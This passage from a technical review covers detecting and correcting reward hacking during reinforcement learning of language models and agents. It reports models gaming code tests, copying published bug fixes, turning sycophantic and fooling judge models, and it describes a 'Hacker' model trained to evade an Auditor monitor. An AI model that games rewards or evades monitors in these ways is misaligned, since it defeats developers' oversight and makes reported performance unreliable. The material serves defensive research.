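These margins apply to a single score, but detecting a decline means comparing two scores, each with its own error. If two checkpoints answer separate sets of 500 questions, the margin on the difference is ±6.2 points, so Verma's claim that 500 questions can resolve a gap of 5 points is too optimistic in that case. The claim can hold if both checkpoints answer the same questions, because part of the error then cancels. For example, if exactly one of the two checkpoints is right on 20% of the questions, the margin on the difference is about ±3.9 points.

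The search agent with five reward terms fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, a drop of 6.9 points. If each checkpoint were tested on 36 separate questions from a single dataset, the margin of error on that difference would be about ±19 points, so the drop would look like noise. With 500 questions, the margin would be about ±5 points.

More questions do not reduce the differences between training runs. To find out whether a new reward works better than the old one, engineers have to train several agents with each. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, the number of runs per reward is roughly

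2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seeds. Verma estimates σ at about 5 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points then takes about 16 runs per reward, and detecting one of 2 points takes nearly 100. A collapse of 20 or 30 points is far easier to confirm.

### A checkpoint that was partly lucky

Verma at first chose checkpoints using only about 36 questions per dataset. At step 750, one version of the search agent scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. With 500 questions per dataset, the scores were 55.6% and 35.0%. The 11-point drop on TriviaQA is equivalent to four questions in a set of 36. Some neighbouring checkpoints also swapped ranks with the larger sets.

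Both scores fell because a score picked for being the highest tends to be a lucky one. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each answers its own 36 random questions. The best of the ten will score about 63% on average. With 500 questions each, it will score about 53%. Giving every checkpoint the same questions reduces this effect but does not remove it.

Random error in scores can mislead engineers who are looking for exploits. A lucky early score makes later, ordinary scores look like a decline, and a lucky late score can hide a real decline. Repeatedly selecting on a measure also mildly optimises for it, so engineers should keep a separate set of questions for the final evaluation.

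### Recording whole episodes

Accuracy shows that something has gone wrong but not what the agent is doing. Verma therefore wrote a structured record of every episode to a log. The main fields were:

| Field | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Each reward term | Which term is rising |
| Exact match and word overlap with the reference | Whether the answer is right |
| Search queries | Repeated or aimless searching |
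| Number of turns and tool calls | Loops and excessive tool use |
| Retrieved documents and grounding | Answers from memory |
| Type of failure | Bad retrieval, or a good result badly used |

In Verma's sample record, the agent searches three times for the capital of Burkina Faso and answers "Ouagadougou is the capital…". This is correct but scores zero on exact match because it contains extra words. The log lists the failure as imprecise extraction. An engineer who saw only the accuracy figure might have tried to improve the search. Across the whole log, imprecise answers were the main problem on Natural Questions. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, the searches often missed the relevant page.

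The software reconstructed much of this record from the transcript using code similar to the reward code, so a parsing error could corrupt both the record and the reward. Verma recommends keeping the original text and noting the reward and parser versions, so that engineers can rescore old episodes after a correction. When the full log is too large, Verma suggests recording every evaluation episode and a sample of the training episodes.

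Verma thinks the log would have exposed the search agent's reward hacking. This is plausible, but nobody tested it on that run. There is better evidence that reading episodes during training works. In 2025, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read a frontier model's written reasoning while it trained. According to *CoT Monitoring*, this uncovered exploits and bugs that engineers could patch during the run, and it worked much better than reading only the model's actions and outputs.

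### Sudden declines as agents improve

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, were among the first to study detection systematically. They trained agents of different sizes on nine faulty rewards in simulations of road traffic, COVID policy and insulin dosing, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the faults into three types:

| Type of misspecification | Example from the traffic simulation | Rewards tested | True reward fell with size |
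|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right qualities with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological: a different quantity stands for the same idea | Average speed instead of commute time | 4 | 3 |
| Scope: the measurement covers too small an area or time | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

In four of these five failures, the true reward dropped abruptly once the agent passed a certain size. When the reward was average speed, smaller agents let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway drove faster and the average speed rose. But the average commute became longer because the stopped car never arrived.

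An engineer who extrapolated from the smaller agents would not have predicted this. Checking that the proxy and true rewards were correlated would not have been enough either, because in most settings they stayed positively correlated even in agents that exploited the reward. More training can also reverse an early improvement. In Riverraid, when the proxy reward put too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell.

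Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task called Polynomaly for cases where the true reward cannot be observed. Given a trusted agent of moderate ability, a detector must classify another agent's behaviour as acceptable or not. Their detectors compared the two agents' action probabilities, on the assumption that a large difference might indicate an exploit.

They measured each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad agent a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing scores 0.5. One detector, which averaged the differences over an episode, scored 0.89 on one traffic task but 0.45 on the COVID task. Another, which measured how much the differences varied, scored 0.88 on the COVID task but 0.57 on a traffic task. Each task had only 10 to 23 agents, so these scores are imprecise. The approach also has a basic weakness because a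 much better agent will differ from the trusted one too.

### What later work has added

In a later study, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six kinds of detector and tested them across 15 environments. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78.4% of the episodes the detectors flagged were real cases of reward hacking, and the detectors found 81.7% of all cases. The labels for the other 13,091 episodes came from agreement between at least three of the detectors, which Shihab and colleagues acknowledge is circular. Two of the six detectors also compare the proxy with the true objective, so they need information that is assumed to be missing in Polynomaly.

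For language models, *RH-Detect* found AUROC scores between 0.82 and 0.96 on its main task, but the strongest detectors did worse on long episodes of tool use. *hacktrace* (2026) uses small classifiers that read a coding model's internal activity as it writes, so they can flag a shortcut before the code is finished. It also counts failed attempts to cheat, which don't show up in the reward curve because they earn no extra reward.

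Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. *SearchArt* updates its auditing instructions after each experiment and accepts an update only if it finds at least 95% of known exploits and wrongly flags fewer than 5% of clean episodes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 episodes contain an exploit. A detector at these limits would find 19 of them and wrongly flag about 49 clean episodes. Only about 28% of its alarms would be real, so someone would still have to check the flagged episodes.

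Other researchers have tried to predict when exploits will become common. *SimHack* (2026) learns from a few earlier training runs and simulates how a planned run will reinforce or suppress different behaviours. It found that a model that cheats more often at the start does not necessarily begin large-scale reward hacking sooner. Using its predictions to choose training problems delayed reward hacking in later runs.

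The link between capability and exploitation looks less simple than it did in 2022. Rogero (2026) concludes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models use more sophisticated exploits, but that the evidence is mixed on whether they exploit rewards more often.

### Training an auditor against a hacker

The detectors above look for differences from normal behaviour or for exploits that people have already labelled. Beigi and colleagues' method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, generates its own exploits to learn from. It applies to a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score answers. The reward model stays fixed throughout.

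In the first stage, the Hacker, a language model, trains to get high scores from the reward model while evading the Auditor. Its reward is

R + 0.5 × log A

minus a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. R is the reward model's score, and A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuinely good. If A is 0.9, the Hacker loses about 0.05. If A is 0.1, it loses about 1.15.

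The Auditor, a small network that reads the reward model's internal activity, learns from two sets of examples. The genuine ones are answers that people preferred and that also pass a separate check. The exploits come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may really be good, so Beigi and colleagues filter them with the score

S = (1 − C) × G

G measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures whether, inside the reward model, the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does. For example, if the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 3 and the Hacker's 5, G is 1. If C is 0.9, the answer resembles a real improvement and S is only 0.1, whereas a C of 0.2 gives an S of 0.8 and the answer is likely an exploit.

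The two networks train in turn. At first the Auditor updates once for every five Hacker updates, and later only when it is failing to detect the Hacker's exploits. It also trains on up to 1,000 older exploits it had missed, so that it does not forget them.

In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train a new model from the same starting point as the Hacker. Its reward is

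R × A^γ

where γ sets how strongly doubt reduces the reward. They used 2 for most tasks and 3 for code. On high-scoring answers, the Auditor's average confidence was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ at 2, an answer with a confidence of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with 0.21 keeps 4%. The scores must be positive for this to work, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

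The results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model were:

| Measure | Before RL | Ordinary RL | RL with a retrained reward model | RL with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Response length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of visible code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Code problems solved on the first attempt | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

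Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Beigi and colleagues used the Hacker's exploits to retrain the reward model. Comparing this approach with the Auditor suggests that the Auditor adds something beyond the collection of exploits. Even with the Auditor, the model still gamed code tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

An Auditor works best on the kind of exploit it was trained on. One trained on sycophancy detected excessive length fairly well, but did little better than guessing on code. When it guided training on code, the gaming rate fell from 61.3% to 48.2%, whereas with an Auditor trained on code the rate fell to 19.6%.

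### Whether a frozen auditor stays reliable

Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor can safely stay frozen because it has already faced a Hacker that was trying to evade it, and ordinary training puts it under less pressure. The low exploit rates at the end of training support this to some extent. So does the Auditor's use of the frozen reward model's internal activity, which the model being trained can influence only through the text it writes.

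But they do not report the Auditor's accuracy on answers from late in the second stage, which the claim is about. They report that it wrongly flags 4% to 7% of genuine answers and misses 5% to 9% of exploits. Those figures seem to come from an easier test than the one behind its AUROC scores of 0.79 to 0.84, since a detector with such low error rates would have an AUROC of at least 0.85.

The pressure in the second stage is milder in some respects, but the penalty for moving away from the original model was half as large as the Hacker's, which leaves more room to find answers that the Hacker never tried. Beigi and colleagues also criticise a retrained reward model as a one-time fix that a model can eventually get around, and the same objection applies to a frozen Auditor.

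Wong and colleagues' results give reason to doubt the claim, because the accuracy of the monitors they tested before training was a poor guide to reliability during it. Those monitors had not trained against a Hacker, however, so the finding does not refute the claim. To test it, researchers could label a few hundred answers from the last steps of training and measure the Auditor's errors again. Until someone does, rechecking the Auditor regularly is safer than assuming it still works.

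### What to do after finding an exploit

When developers detect an exploit, they usually stop the run, return to an earlier checkpoint, change the form of the reward, and test again for a new exploit. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

Engineers decide when to stop training mostly by rule of thumb. Verma recommends stopping to audit the reward when it rises while held-out accuracy falls. Continuing rarely makes sense once an exploit dominates, and Wang's collapsed agents did not recover with more training. But a single low accuracy score may be noise, so engineers should look for a fall larger than the margin of error and check the transcripts to confirm the exploit.

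No experiment seems to have directly tested returning to an earlier checkpoint, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Wang could not revive a collapsed agent by correcting its training, which favours returning to a checkpoint. But in *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model that had already learned to cheat recovered when researchers subtracted reward for detected exploits, and its true performance continued to improve. The results may differ because a model can recover as long as it still sometimes succeeds without cheating; Wang's agent had no successes left to reinforce.

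If engineers return to an earlier checkpoint, they should choose one from before the exploit appeared, even if a later one scores higher. *Checking the Checkers* describes six models first trained on examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of them began to exploit the reward within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. *Countdown-Code* reports that cheating stayed near zero throughout training when every cheating example had been removed beforehand.

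Changing the reward has the best experimental support. In Li and colleagues' controlled comparisons, gating worked better than smaller weights. The penalties in *Countdown-Code* also worked, but they require a way to detect the exploit. The right change depends on the fault. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which led the judge model to accept wrong answers. The researchers added a check on the style of its output, and follow-up runs showed no exploitation of this kind.

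*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's language models, describes a similar correction in a large training run. Agents asked to repair a bug sometimes downloaded a newer version of the software and copied the published fix. When a grading model confirmed this, the training software set the attempt's reward to zero before calculating the advantages. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the run, though this figure leaves out any that the grading model missed. The report also compares training with and without the grading model but gives no exploit rate for the run without it.

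There is also good reason to retest environments after repairs, because closing one loophole often leaves others open. Before training, the MiMo team had an agent search the environments for exploits, fixed those it found and ran the search again. Each round exposed more weaknesses, until the agent could find none. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a task that an agent could pass with fake packages, processes or program files, so blocking one method would have left the other two.

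A clean result soon after the repair may not last. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that models could abandon an exploit and later return to it, especially when honest work earned little reward in the meantime. A small sample can also miss a rare exploit. If a reviewer finds no exploit in 100 random transcripts, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 2% takes about 150 clean transcripts, and ruling out 1% takes about 300. These limits apply only to exploits that the reviewer can recognise.
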